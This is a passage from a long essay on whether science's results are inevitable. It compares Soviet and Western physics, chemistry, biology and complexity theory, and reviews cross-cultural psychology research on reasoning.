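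The Soviet record fits this account poorly. In 1958 David Finkelstein found a description of the collapse that runs smoothly through r_s, which he called a "perfect unidirectional membrane". According to Furlan, few people in the West paid attention to the paper, but Landau and his colleagues did. That year Wheeler told a conference in Brussels that radiation or some new state of matter would probably stop the collapse. He changed his mind in about 1962. Novikov simply accepted the results of his calculations.

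Zel'dovich's group also studied how frozen stars behave. According to *Spectroscopic Binaries and Collapsed Stars* (2018), Zel'dovich credited his collaborator Oktay Guseinov with the idea of looking for visible stars orbiting unseen companions. Zel'dovich and Novikov worked out that gas falling onto the companion should give off X-rays. Ruffini (2009), in *Moments with Yakov Borisovich Zeldovich*, recalls that this subject was not developed in the West and that Russian and Indian researchers came to dominate it. Zel'dovich later argued that a spinning black hole should radiate and slow down, shortly before Stephen Hawking found that even a non-spinning one should radiate. Thinking about how these objects appear from far away may have helped with this work, because astronomers observe them from a distance.

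Wheeler popularised the term "black hole" from 1967, and Soviet authors were using it by the early 1970s. The outside view then returned as what Weinberg describes as the "membrane paradigm", in which physicists treat the hole's boundary as if it were a physical surface. It gives the same answers as the usual description for anything measurable and makes some calculations easier. The two pictures are therefore different formulations of the same physics for anyone who stays outside. They differ more for someone who falls in, because the outside description stops at r_s.

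### Superconductivity from two directions

Many metals lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature, T_c. In 1950 Vitaly Ginzburg and Landau described this without knowing its cause. They assumed that a quantity Ψ measures how superconducting the metal is at each point, and that its energy contains the terms

α|Ψ|² + ½β|Ψ|⁴,

with further terms for magnetic fields and for changes in Ψ from place to place. Above T_c, α is positive and the energy is lowest when Ψ is zero. Below T_c, α is negative and the lowest energy is at |Ψ|² = −α/β. Alexei Abrikosov, another member of Landau's school, used the theory to show that superconductors fall into two types, which behave differently in strong magnetic fields.

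In 1957 the Americans John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer (BCS) identified the cause. Vibrations of the metal's atoms make electrons attract one another weakly and form pairs. With this pairing, an electron whose energy would differ by ξ from a reference level in the ordinary metal needs an energy of √(ξ² + Δ²). At ξ = 0 this energy is still Δ, so there is a gap of that size.

Gor'kov joined the two theories in 1959. Close to T_c the gap is small, so he could expand the BCS equations in powers of Δ and keep the first few terms. The result was the Ginzburg–Landau equation, with Ψ proportional to Δ. In a uniform metal with N electrons per unit volume, it gives

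|Ψ|² = (N/2)(1 − T/T_c), or Δ ≈ 3.06 kT_c √(1 − T/T_c),

where k is Boltzmann's constant. The electric charge in the equation turned out to be twice an electron's, because it belongs to a pair. Ginzburg and Landau had seen no reason for it to differ from the charge of a single electron. Gor'kov could also calculate Abrikosov's distinction from the properties of the metal, and predicted that pure niobium could belong to the second type, as it does. Mathematicians took much longer to make the link exact. *Microscopic Derivation of Ginzburg-Landau Theory* (2011) gives the first rigorous proof.

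These theories never competed, since one describes the whole metal and the other its electrons, but physicists in the two countries judged the BCS theory differently. Gor'kov recalls that Soviet theorists accepted it at once, unlike many in the West. Landau had already explained why liquid helium can flow without friction. A fluid moving at speed V can lose energy only by creating a disturbance with energy E and momentum p, which requires V to be greater than E/p. If E/p always stays above some positive value, a slow enough flow meets no resistance. A gap in the electrons' energies would likewise let current flow through a metal without resistance, so Landau's school was expecting one. In 1960, however, Abrikosov and Gor'kov found that magnetic impurities can close the gap before they destroy the superconductivity, so the school had accepted a correct theory partly for a reason that does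 not hold in general.

Differences between Soviet schools could matter as much as the border. In October 1957 Bogolyubov presented his own version of the theory of superconductivity at Landau's seminar. He explained his formal method, which relied on a principle about "dangerous" diagrams, and Landau kept asking for the physics behind it. The argument ended when Bogolyubov wrote out Cooper's 1956 calculation on the blackboard, showing that even a very weak attraction makes electrons pair up. Landau's group had overlooked Cooper's paper and the first short announcement by Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer. Bogolyubov cited that announcement in his own paper, so the border alone cannot explain why the group missed it. *Remembering Nikolai Nikolaevich Bogoliubov* (2009), written from Bogolyubov's side, complains that Landau's followers seldom mentioned his work on superconductivity.

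### Does the universe have to begin in a singularity?

In the simplest models of an expanding universe, the density was infinite at the start. In the late 1950s Landau asked whether such a singularity is a general feature of Einstein's theory or appears only because the models are perfectly symmetrical.

To find out, he proposed counting the functions of position that can be freely chosen in a solution with a singularity. Four such functions can specify any possible state of an empty universe, so a solution that allows four is general. One that allows fewer needs special starting conditions, and a small disturbance will spoil it.

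Lifshitz and Isaak Khalatnikov applied this test to solutions in which distances change as powers of the time t since the singularity. Belinski (2014), in *On the cosmological singularity*, explains the most general of these. Distances in three directions change as t^p₁, t^p₂ and t^p₃, where

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1 and p₁² + p₂² + p₃² = 1.

For example, the powers can be −3/13, 4/13 and 12/13. One is always negative, so a universe traced back towards t = 0 stretches in one direction and shrinks in the other two. Lifshitz and Khalatnikov found only three free functions in this solution, and in 1963 they concluded that a universe without special symmetry would have no singularity.

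Penrose's theorem of 1965 undermined their conclusion. He considered a closed surface around a collapsing star from which even outgoing light rays draw together. He proved, without assuming any symmetry, that if energy is never negative, gravity keeps focusing the rays and at least one path of light must end. Hawking extended the approach to the whole universe. *The nature of spacetime singularities* credits these theorems with the first convincing evidence that singularities occur from a very wide range of starting conditions. Weinberg's guide records that Soviet physicists argued for the opposite conclusion before conceding.

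Lifshitz and Khalatnikov had counted correctly but wrongly assumed that every singularity follows fixed powers of time. With Vladimir Belinski, they dropped the extra condition that had removed the fourth function and found that the powers then hold only for a while. As t approaches zero, terms that the calculation had left out grow until they change all three powers. In the example, −3/13, 4/13 and 12/13 become 3/7, −2/7 and 6/7, so the first direction now shrinks and the second stretches. The powers change infinitely many times before t = 0.

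A single number u describes each set of powers:

p₁ = −u/(1 + u + u²), p₂ = (1 + u)/(1 + u + u²), p₃ = u(1 + u)/(1 + u + u²).

At each change u falls by one, as from 3 to 2 in the example. When the result would be less than one, u becomes the reciprocal of that result instead, and a new series begins. A universe that starts with u = 2.41 begins its next three series at 2.44, 2.28 and 3.60. One that starts with u = 2.42 begins them at 2.38, 2.63 and 1.60. The small initial difference soon grows large, so the oscillation is chaotic. In America, Charles Misner independently found the same behaviour in 1969 in a simpler model universe, which he named the Mixmaster after a kitchen mixer.

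Penrose's theorem shows that some paths must end but gives almost no information about what happens where they end. The Soviet method describes what happens there, but nobody has proved that description in general. *Construction of oscillatory singularities* (2012) notes that after forty years nobody knew whether the description was correct for universes without symmetry. Goldstein (2025), in *Some exact results on the Belinski-Khalatnikov-Lifshitz scenario*, starts from the simplified equations that the three physicists expected to hold near a singularity and proves that these equations lead to one.

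The Soviet group might have corrected itself without Penrose's theorem. Belinski dates the group's work on the oscillations mainly to 1963–1968, so it may have begun before the theorem appeared. He recalls that the theorem stimulated the search but gave no direct help. He also holds that nobody could have drawn a conclusion about general solutions from the 1963 result, although *Recent developments concerning generic spacelike singularities* (2013) confirms that Lifshitz and Khalatnikov did. Belinski is defending his own side, but the missing function gave the group an obvious place to look.

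### Pancakes first or galaxies first?

Zel'dovich and the American cosmologist Jim Peebles disagreed about whether large or small structures formed first in the universe. *Dark Matter* (2009) calls their theories the "Moscow" and "Princeton" scenarios. In Zel'dovich's 1970 theory, matter first collects into huge flat sheets, which then break up into galaxies. In Peebles's theory, small systems form first, and gravity gathers them into galaxies and clusters.

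Zel'dovich assumed that, apart from the general expansion, each piece of matter keeps drifting the way it started. The density at a point is then the average density divided by

(1 − Dλ₁)(1 − Dλ₂)(1 − Dλ₃).

Here λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ measure how strongly the surrounding matter converges along three perpendicular directions, and D grows with time. Suppose they are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. When D reaches 0.9, a cube of matter has shrunk, relative to the general expansion, to 10 per cent of its length in the first direction, 55 per cent in the second and 82 per cent in the third. It is now a slab 22 times as dense as average. The three values are rarely equal, so collapse usually starts along one direction and forms what Zel'dovich called a pancake.

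This calculation does not settle which sizes come first, because that depends on whether small lumps in the early universe survived. Zel'dovich considered lumps of a type that light would have smoothed out unless they were very large, while Peebles favoured another type that could survive when small.

They also had different evidence. Peebles worked with counts of galaxies on photographs, which show where galaxies lie on the sky but not how far away they are. Astronomers at Tartu in Soviet Estonia also collected distances. *Structure and Evolution of Regular Galaxies* (2021), a memoir by one of them, explains that they wanted a way to choose between the theories. They reasoned that very large groups of galaxies change slowly and so should preserve traces of how they formed. In 1977 and 1978 they reported that galaxies lie in chains and sheets around large empty regions, a pattern astronomers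 now call the cosmic web. *Yakov Zeldovich and the Cosmic Web Paradigm* (2014) reports that the pancake model passed most of the group's early tests and the Princeton model failed them all. Peebles and Zel'dovich both attended the 1977 meeting in Tallinn where astronomers discussed such results.

Structures nevertheless turned out to form in an order closer to the one Peebles proposed. In the early 1980s many cosmologists thought the universe's unseen matter might consist of neutrinos, which move so fast that they would have erased small lumps. Simulations showed that galaxies would then have formed too late. Cold dark matter, which consists of slower particles, leaves the small lumps in place, so small objects form first. Astronomers have since found galaxies from the universe's first few hundred million years, while superclusters are still coming together. But cosmologists still use Zel'dovich's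 approximation, and large surveys have confirmed his web of sheets, threads and voids.

So both men were partly right. The early tests were weak evidence about the order in which cosmic structures formed, because the Tartu astronomers had compared shapes, and cold dark matter produces a similar web with small structures forming first.

### Theories and the Communist Party

Party officials had almost no say in any of these disputes. In other fields they intervened directly.

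In 1947 Andrei Zhdanov, who led the party's cultural campaigns, accused Western physicists of drawing the idealist conclusion from quantum mechanics that reality depends on the mind. This was awkward for Soviet followers of Niels Bohr, who held that one cannot speak of a particle's properties apart from the experiment that measures them. Dmitry Blokhintsev proposed instead that the theory describes large collections of similarly prepared particles, not individual ones. Vladimir Fock defended the core of Bohr's view and argued that it was compatible with materialism, since measuring instruments are physical objects and don't need an observer's mind. Blokhintsev and Fock used the same equations and expected the same results, but disagreed about what the theory describes. Western physicists also disagreed about this, and in 1952 David Bohm published a version of quantum mechanics in which particles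 follow definite paths.

In 1951 a conference in Moscow condemned the chemist Linus Pauling's theory of resonance as idealist. The theory described benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, as a mixture of two structures. In each, single and double bonds alternate round the ring, but in opposite positions. All six bonds in the real molecule are equal, so neither structure exists by itself. The conference objected that the theory explained a real substance by means of imaginary ones, and the theory's leading Soviet supporters, Yakov Syrkin and Mirra Dyatkina, had to renounce it. The objection had some merit, but it concerned only how the theory was formulated. Chemists can also describe benzene by spreading electrons over the whole ring, and the two methods give the same energies if carried far enough. Resonance gradually returned to Soviet chemistry after Stalin's death in 1953.

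In biology the party imposed different content. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko denied that genes exist and claimed that plants pass on changes they acquire from their surroundings. With Stalin's support he had his doctrine declared official in August 1948. Thousands of biologists lost their posts or had to change subjects. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading geneticist, had already died in prison in 1943. Lysenko's power lasted until Nikita Khrushchev's fall in 1964, eleven years after James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. The harvests he promised never came, and other researchers could not reproduce his results. Lysenko's biology did differ in content from genetics, but it fails Hacking's condition because it was clearly less successful.

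Physicists were better protected. Gor'kov attributes this to their work on nuclear weapons, which raised their prestige and gave them some independence.

### Two discoveries of NP-completeness

The clearest independent discovery of the period came from theoretical computer science. Many problems have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. For example, a computer can quickly check whether one choice of values satisfies a logical formula with 100 true-or-false variables. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ choices, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

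Computer scientists call such problems NP if the number of steps needed to check a solution grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved that the formula problem is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every NP problem. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that many familiar problems are NP-complete too.

Leonid Levin reached similar results in Moscow. *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* (Trakhtenbrot, 1984) reports that Levin spoke about them at seminars in Moscow and Leningrad in 1971. He submitted a paper in June 1972, and it was published in 1973. Cook's and Karp's work did not reach the Soviet Union before 1973, and the audience at a Soviet conference on complexity in March 1973 still knew nothing of it.

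The two sides came to the question differently. Trakhtenbrot contrasts Americans who wanted to measure how much work a computation takes with Soviet mathematicians trained in logic, who had been arguing since the 1950s about *perebor*, or exhaustive search. In 1959 the influential Sergei Yablonsky claimed to have proved that some problems cannot be solved without it. Andrei Kolmogorov, Levin's supervisor, disputed this. For years the main Soviet example was finding the smallest circuit for a given task, a problem that nobody had proved to be NP-complete when Trakhtenbrot wrote.

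Levin himself was interested in the fastest possible search. He found a method that solves any problem of this kind in a fixed multiple of the time the best program would take, even if nobody knows what that program is. The method runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter ones more time and checks every answer. A program 20 bits long gets roughly a millionth of the time, so the search takes about a million times as long as that program alone, however large the problem becomes. In *Hardness of Search Problems* Levin recalls that Kolmogorov found the method too straightforward to publish but liked the proof that some problems are universal, Levin's word for NP-complete. Levin thought the universal problems he had found were of narrow interest. He and Kolmogorov agreed to put both results in one paper.

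The paper covered six problems, some of which were also on Karp's list. According to Trakhtenbrot, its version of the result was slightly stronger. *Levin's great discoveries* (2011) explains that Levin's way of translating one problem into another carries more information than Cook's. Both men had learned the theory of computation that Alan Turing and others developed in the 1930s, so anyone who combined that theory with an interest in search could have reached the question.

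### How long the differences lasted

The dates in the table are approximate, because several of these differences faded slowly.

| Case | Kind of difference | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen and collapsed stars | Formulation, except inside the hole | Early 1960s to early 1970s |
| Ginzburg–Landau and BCS | Level of description | 1957 to 1959 |
| General solutions without a singularity | Content | 1963 to the late 1960s |
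| Order of cosmic structure | Content | 1970 to the mid-1980s |
| Quantum mechanics | Ontology | Still open, in every country |
| Resonance in chemistry | Formulation, suppressed by force | 1951 to about 1960 |
| Lysenko's biology | Content, imposed by force | 1948 to 1964 |
| NP-completeness | Route | 1971 to 1973 |

Apart from Lysenko's biology, the two differences in content both concerned the early universe, where physicists then had few observations to guide them. Soviet and Western physicists had no such differences over superconductivity, which both could test in a laboratory. Neither dispute about the early universe cleanly split Soviet physicists from Western ones. Leonid Ozernoi, another Soviet astrophysicist, had a theory of galaxy formation that competed with Zel'dovich's, and the American Misner arrived at the same oscillating universe as Landau's students.

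## Do people raised in different cultures reason differently enough to change a science?

Soviet and Western physicists had learned the same physics before their research traditions diverged. Astronomers and mathematicians in China, Japan and India seem to offer a better test of whether different minds reach different theories, because they grew up with other languages, schools and philosophies. But people can grow up very differently and still reason in much the same way. Psychologists have tried to measure how much reasoning varies between cultures, mostly by comparing East Asians with Americans.

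### Holistic and analytic thought

In *Culture and Systems of Thought* (2001), Nisbett, Peng and colleagues argue that East Asians think more holistically and Westerners more analytically. In their terms, holistic thinkers take in a whole scene, explain events by the relationships between things, and look for a middle way between opposing claims. Analytic thinkers pick out an object, put it in a category, apply rules about that category, and try hard to avoid contradictions.

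The psychologists trace the difference to how people lived in ancient China and Greece. Chinese farmers depended on their neighbours and answered to officials, so they had to pay close attention to the people around them. Greeks who lived by herding, fishing and trade had more freedom to act independently and to argue. These social habits may have shaped how each people thought about nature. Aristotle explained a stone's fall by a property of the stone, while Chinese thinkers looked for influences in its surroundings. If this is right, agreements between Chinese and European science are stronger evidence for inevitabilism, because they came from people who thought differently.

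Much of the evidence comes from simple tasks. Takahiko Masuda and Nisbett showed Japanese and American participants animated underwater scenes and asked what they had seen. The two groups mentioned details of the main fish equally often, but the Japanese made about 70 per cent more statements about the background. Changing the background also made it harder for the Japanese, but not the Americans, to recognise a fish they had seen before.

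In another experiment, people sorted cartoon animals by planet. Animals with at least three of five features, such as a curly tail, came from Venus, and the rest came from Saturn. When an animal fitted the rule for one planet but looked more like the animals from the other, East Asians made more mistakes than Americans. The groups did equally well when they learned from examples without a rule. Asian Americans performed almost exactly like European Americans, which suggests that the difference comes from upbringing and can disappear when families move.

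To study how people reason about contradiction, Kaiping Peng and Nisbett asked 32 Chinese and 34 American graduate students in the natural sciences about a conflict between mothers and daughters. The Chinese students looked for a compromise in 72 per cent of their responses, and the Americans in 26 per cent. They also gave other students pairs of research findings that seemed to conflict. Americans who read both findings believed the more plausible one more strongly than Americans who had read it alone. Chinese students who read both found them equally plausible. Accepting both broke no rule of logic, because the findings did not strictly contradict each other. For example, one said that older prisoners are more likely to be serving long sentences for violent crimes, and the other that they are less likely to commit new ones.

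In the experiment closest to science, people explained physical events. Chinese participants referred to the surroundings more often than Americans when the cause was unclear and seemed to involve water, air or magnetism. For levers and colliding balls, the two groups gave almost identical explanations. This suggests that culture matters most at the start of an inquiry, before anyone has found a way to make the cause clear.

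Korean and American students also did equally well on logic problems that had no everyday content. The Koreans were more likely to reject a valid argument if its conclusion was implausible, so both groups could follow logic but differed in how far they trusted it over experience.

### Repeating the experiments

Other researchers have had mixed results with these tasks. *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010), a review of ten years of work, reports that many researchers had repeated and extended the findings on contradiction. But *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?* (2015) describes three experiments, two of them based on Peng and Nisbett's own, in which Eastern and Western participants behaved much alike.

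Questionnaires show a regional pattern. PsyPost's *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* covers an analysis of 28 countries in which South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong scored highest. However, the questionnaire measures how much people see themselves as contradictory and changeable, not how they judge two conflicting claims.

The evidence on perception is also mixed. In *Investigating the Geography of Thought Across Eleven Countries*, Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues (2025) tested 993 students on tasks that used hidden shapes and large figures made of small ones. Results differed between countries, but not in the expected pattern. Filipino students performed much like Slovaks, according to the University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026). In *Do Easterners and Westerners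 Differ in Visual Cognition?*, American and Asian students at US universities showed few consistent differences on three visual tasks.

Some experiments did find differences between cultures. *Exploring cross-cultural variations in visual attention patterns inside and outside national borders* reports an eye-tracking experiment with 242 people in virtual reality. Participants from Taiwan looked at scenes more holistically than those from Czechia, Ghana and Turkey, but people in eastern Turkey also looked more holistically than people in western Turkey. In *Do Semantically Consistent Scenes Sharpen Perceived Object Representations Across Different Cultures?*, a fitting background changed how sharp an object looked to Malaysian-Chinese participants but not to White British ones. Individual differences in holistic or analytic style did not explain this, so the two cultures may differ in a way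 that Nisbett's terms don't describe.

In *Cognitive diversity in context*, Carstensen, Cao and colleagues (2024) report robust differences in the predicted direction between American and Chinese adults on only five of twelve tasks. They then gave four tasks to children aged 3 to 12 and analysed the results for 225 of them.

| What the children did | United States | China | As predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
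| Chose a relationship, not an object, as the cause | 38% | 41% | No clear difference |
| Mentioned the main object in a picture first | 86% | 81% | Yes |
| Explained behaviour by the situation (average number of times) | 0.58 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Chose the sticker with the unusual colour | 61% | 76% | No, the reverse |

The difference in the picture task is reliable but small. Someone who guessed a child's country from whether one description began with the main object would be right only about 52 or 53 times in 100.

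The differences also don't seem to form a single style. Carstensen and colleagues cite earlier work that used ten measures of cognitive style and ten of social outlook, and found little evidence of consistent individual differences behind the contrast between groups. It is therefore doubtful that one holistic way of thinking shaped everything from Chinese astronomers' planetary tables to their proofs.

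Most of these participants were students, which limits what the experiments can show. In *Many Labs 2*, which repeated well-known psychology experiments at many sites, results varied little between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic cultures and other cultures. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reply that its samples were too alike for a strong test, with 39 per cent based in the United States. Schools around the world now teach similar mathematics and science, so modern students may reason more alike than ancient scholars did.

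Research on people who never went to school gives some idea of how large such differences can get. In the 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told villagers in Uzbekistan that all bears in the snowy Far North are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what colour the bears are there. Fewer than 30 per cent of illiterate peasants drew the conclusion in problems like this. Sylvia Scribner, an American psychologist, later gave similar problems to Maya people in Mexico and Vai people in Liberia. They justified less than 2 per cent of their wrong answers using only what the experimenter had told them. For the rest, they mostly relied on their own experience, for instance by saying that they did not know the person in the problem. Villagers and schoolchildren seem to have differed mainly in whether they would accept a stranger's premises, and a little schooling was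 enough to change that.

### Does Chinese make it hard to reason about what is not the case?

Language may also lead people to reason differently. A counterfactual is a statement about what would follow if something false were true. Scientists rely on counterfactuals in thought experiments, and mathematicians reason similarly when they assume the opposite of what they want to prove.

In *The Linguistic Shaping of Thought* (1981), the American psychologist Alfred Bloom claimed that Chinese speakers find counterfactuals harder than English speakers do. English marks counterfactuals with verb forms, as in "if he had known, he would have come". Chinese generally uses an ordinary if–then sentence and leaves the listener to work out from the context that the "if" part is false. Bloom wrote a story about what Bier, a European philosopher who could not read Chinese, would have discovered if he had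 been able to. Almost all American readers of one version understood that Bier had not made the discoveries, but few readers in Taiwan did.

Terry Kit-fong Au, a psychologist who grew up speaking Chinese in Hong Kong, thought the problem was Bloom's Chinese. In 1983 she published five studies testing this. One used a new story about an explorer who sees people drinking a broth made from a human body and runs away. The story explains that if he had understood their language, he would have learned that the dead man was a hero whose virtues they hoped to acquire. Bilingual students in Hong Kong had little trouble with it in either language. They did worse on Bloom's story in Chinese than in English, but improved greatly once Au rewrote the Chinese to sound more natural. Students who spoke almost no English also did well on her story. Among those learning English, knowledge of English counterfactual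 verb forms was unrelated to how well they reasoned in Chinese.

Bloom replied that Au's story was concrete and easy, while his was abstract. A small effect on difficult texts is therefore still possible, though poor wording explains the original gap at least as well. The Japanese psychologist Yohtaro Takano later argued that other stories of Bloom's were ambiguous, and that readers with more scientific training were more likely to notice the ambiguity.

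Classical Chinese texts show no sign of a handicap either. Christoph Harbsmeier, a historian of Chinese logic, found plenty of counterfactuals in them. When Huan Tan objected to the umbrella heaven model two thousand years ago, he asked what day and night would be like if it were true.

### Disagreements within Greece and China

Nisbett and colleagues took their account of ancient thought from historians and philosophers. They cite Lloyd's *Demystifying Mentalities* (1990), which argues against explaining a people's beliefs by a shared mentality. Lloyd pointed out that the same person may reason very differently in a law court, at a sickbed and in a temple. In later work he found as much variety within Greece and within China as between them.

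Nisbett and colleagues write that the Chinese regarded matter as continuous, while Greeks tended to see a world of separate objects. Democritus did believe in atoms, but Aristotle rejected them. The Stoics, one of the most influential Greek schools, had a holistic theory in which a kind of breath runs through all matter and connects distant parts of the universe. In China, the followers of the philosopher Mozi wrote careful definitions, studied optics and geometry, and analysed arguments, but Nisbett and colleagues treat them as a brief exception.

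They also credit the Chinese with the correct explanation of the tides. In fact, Greek and Chinese scholars both connected the tides with the Moon, Posidonius in the first century BC and Wang Chong in the first century AD. Neither had Newton's explanation, which requires a law of gravity.

The historian Roger Hart objects to treating "China" and "the West" as two units with opposite characters. One of his examples is an arithmetic book, presented as European learning, that the Chinese official Li Zhizao published in 1613 after studying with the Jesuit Matteo Ricci. Li took its problems in fangcheng (a method for solving systems of linear equations) from Chinese books because his European source had nothing as advanced. Daniel Morgan, whose work on Mercury found two planetary traditions within China, also rejects the contrast between geometric Greeks and algebraic Chinese. Chinese scholars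 used similar triangles to estimate the Sun's height, and Greek-speaking astrologers in Egypt used Babylonian arithmetic.

Some contrasts remain despite these objections. Ptolemy used epicycles, for example, while the official Chinese systems calculated without them. But a difference between two groups of specialists is poor evidence that their peoples reasoned differently, especially when each people also had specialists who worked in other ways.

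### Officials and debaters

In *The Way and the Word* (2002), Lloyd and Nathan Sivin, a historian of Chinese science, attribute many of the differences to how scholars made a living. In China, the people who studied the heavens, medicine or philosophy often worked for a ruler or hoped to. They wrote to persuade him and learned from teachers who handed down authoritative texts. These conditions rewarded agreement and encouraged theories that linked the order of the heavens with good government. Greek thinkers had fewer official posts to compete for. Many relied on fees from pupils, whom they attracted by defeating rivals in public debate, where a proof that nobody could dispute was valuable.

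Lloyd and Sivin describe a "cultural manifold", in which ideas, jobs, politics and ways of arguing all influenced one another. They do not claim that institutions alone determined ideas. They partly agree with Nisbett, whose theory also starts from social life, but differ from him over whether social life changed how people's minds worked or only their incentives.

China's history favours the second explanation. Before the first emperor united the country in 221 BC, rival rulers competed for advisers, and scholars travelled between courts to argue for their views. Mozi's followers developed their logic in this period. It fell out of favour under the empire, although the population and its language had hardly changed. But politics may not be the whole reason, because logic also had critics before unification and many of the relevant texts have not survived.

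The Greek side has exceptions too. The kings of Egypt supported scholars at Alexandria, where Euclid probably worked, and Greek mathematicians still wrote proofs. By then the style was well established, and scholars could keep it up after the conditions that first rewarded it had changed.

Individuals could also change how they reasoned. Xu Guangqi, who led the Ming calendar reform, had passed the Chinese civil-service examinations, which tested knowledge of the Confucian classics. In 1607 he and Ricci published a Chinese translation of the first six books of Euclid's *Elements*. His education had not prevented him from learning a different kind of mathematics as an adult.

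### How far apart the starting points were

The psychological differences that hold up are mostly modest ones in what people notice first and how they explain behaviour. They could affect how a science develops, for example by making one question seem more natural than another. There is little evidence that they could keep two groups from accepting the same proof or measurement.

During the Second World War, Sin-Itiro Tomonaga worked in Japan on the quantum theory of light and electrons, with almost no contact with American physicists. He and the Americans Julian Schwinger and Richard Feynman separately found ways to get sensible answers from the theory, and the three shared the 1965 Nobel Prize. Tomonaga's version closely resembled Schwinger's, while Feynman's looked so different that Freeman Dyson had to show that it was equivalent to the other two. Schwinger and Feynman were both born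 in New York in 1918, so if upbringing had shaped their physics, their versions should have been the most alike. Tomonaga had studied in Germany before the war, so this was not a test of separate traditions, but it does suggest that personal style can matter more than culture.

The historical record covers a much narrower range of minds than its variety of languages and customs suggests. Everyone in it had a human brain and senses, worked for a few decades, and learned from other people. Seki and Bernoulli found the same numbers after reading different books, but they reasoned with the same kind of brain.

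## Must every successful science end in the same theories?

Seki and Bernoulli agreed because anyone who adds up powers correctly gets the same numbers. Inevitabilists think nature similarly constrains the rest of science, so that every successful science would reach the same theories, while contingentists think more than one theory could succeed.

### Nature as a constraint

The physicist Steven Weinberg defended the inevitabilist view in *Sokal's Hoax* (1996). He thought the laws of physics are real in much the same sense as rocks. People invent the language for stating the laws, but they can be wrong about the laws themselves, just as they can stub a toe on a rock they hadn't noticed. Like Hacking, he accepted that society may influence which questions scientists ask, but not which answers are correct. Weinberg expected even aliens to have found the same laws, but Whiteson doubts this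 in *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*.

This view doesn't require laws to be exact or final. James Clerk Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism reached their present form only after decades of work by other physicists. They are an approximation that works for weak, slowly changing fields. Within those limits they have lasted a century, and Weinberg expected them to last indefinitely.

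Philosophers often argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. For example, the quantum theory of light and electrons predicts the strength of an electron's magnetism, and measurements agree to about one part in a trillion. A theory unrelated to how electrons behave would be very unlikely to match measurements that closely by luck.

But a theory can succeed without being right about what exists. In 1823 Augustin-Jean Fresnel calculated how much light glass reflects, on the assumption that light is a vibration in an elastic substance called the ether. For light that strikes the glass head-on, the fraction is

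((n − 1)/(n + 1))²,

where n is the speed of light in empty space divided by its speed in the glass. For ordinary glass n is about 1.5, so the glass reflects 4 per cent. Physicists have since abandoned the ether, but Maxwell's equations give the same formula. Nature constrained Fresnel's numbers much more tightly than it constrained his ontology.

### Counting multiple discoveries

If nature determines the answers, different people should keep finding the same ones. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton later examined 264 such cases. In about a fifth of them the discoveries came within a year of each other, and in about a third they were at least ten years apart.

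The historian Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that chance could produce a similar pattern. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people, each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. The probability that exactly k people reach for a given apple is about 1/(e × k!), where e is about 2.718.

| Number of discoverers | Merton's cases | Apples, by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
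| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The match is quite good apart from the last row. But nobody in the model reaches for 368 of the apples, so multiple discoveries can be common even when people miss more than a third of the discoveries within their reach. The model also places everyone at the same tree, which is the assumption a contingentist would question.

Most of the people on these lists had much in common. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, for example, arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. Ogburn and Thomas themselves concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once a culture has the ingredients for it. That claim is at least as much about society as about nature, and it also explains why so many of the discoveries came close together.

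The lists are also biased towards agreement. Two people who study the same thing count as a multiple discovery if they reach the same theory, but if their theories differ, historians call them rivals and leave them off. Even the discoveries on the lists can match only loosely. The historian Thomas Kuhn studied twelve people who grasped at least part of the conservation of energy between 1830 and 1850, and found that few of them had said the same thing.

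### Quarks, phlogiston and peas

To make a strong case, a contingentist needs a rival theory that is as successful as ours and incompatible with it. Trizio, in *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science*, describes two ways people have tried to find such a theory. In the first, rival theories fit the same observations. In the second, which Trizio calls "robust fit", even the accepted observations could have been different, because scientists adjust theories, instruments and methods of analysis until they work together, and more than one combination might work.

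Andrew Pickering made the second kind of argument in *Constructing Quarks* (1984). He held that physicists could have built an equally successful particle physics without quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons. One of his examples concerns a theory that Weinberg helped create, which predicts a slight asymmetry between left and right in atoms. In 1977 groups in Oxford and Seattle looked for this effect in bismuth and found much less than the theory predicted. The next year a Soviet group found it in bismuth, and an accelerator experiment in California found a related effect. Physicists accepted the theory and concluded that something had gone wrong in the Oxford and Seattle experiments. In a passage that Trizio quotes, Pickering writes that particle physicists "never seem to have been obliged to make the decisions they did".

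That may well have been true in 1978. But by 1997 physicists in Colorado had measured the effect in caesium to within half a per cent, and their result agreed with the theory to within about 1 per cent. A contingentist could reply that experimenters had by then built their equipment around the theory. But an experiment built around a theory can still fail to produce the predicted number, as the first two groups had found.

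Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, until Antoine Lavoisier persuaded them that burning things combine with oxygen. Aylward (2019), in *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, reports the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang's view that the phlogiston theory had much in its favour and could have won. For instance, chemists could explain why metals resemble one another by saying that all metals are rich in phlogiston, while Lavoisier had no explanation. Chemists now attribute the resemblance to loosely held electrons, which metals give up when they react with oxygen, so the phlogiston theory might have led chemists towards electrons sooner. But metals also gain weight when they burn, and to explain that, chemists would have needed something like oxygen as well. They would therefore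 most likely have arrived at modern chemistry by another route.

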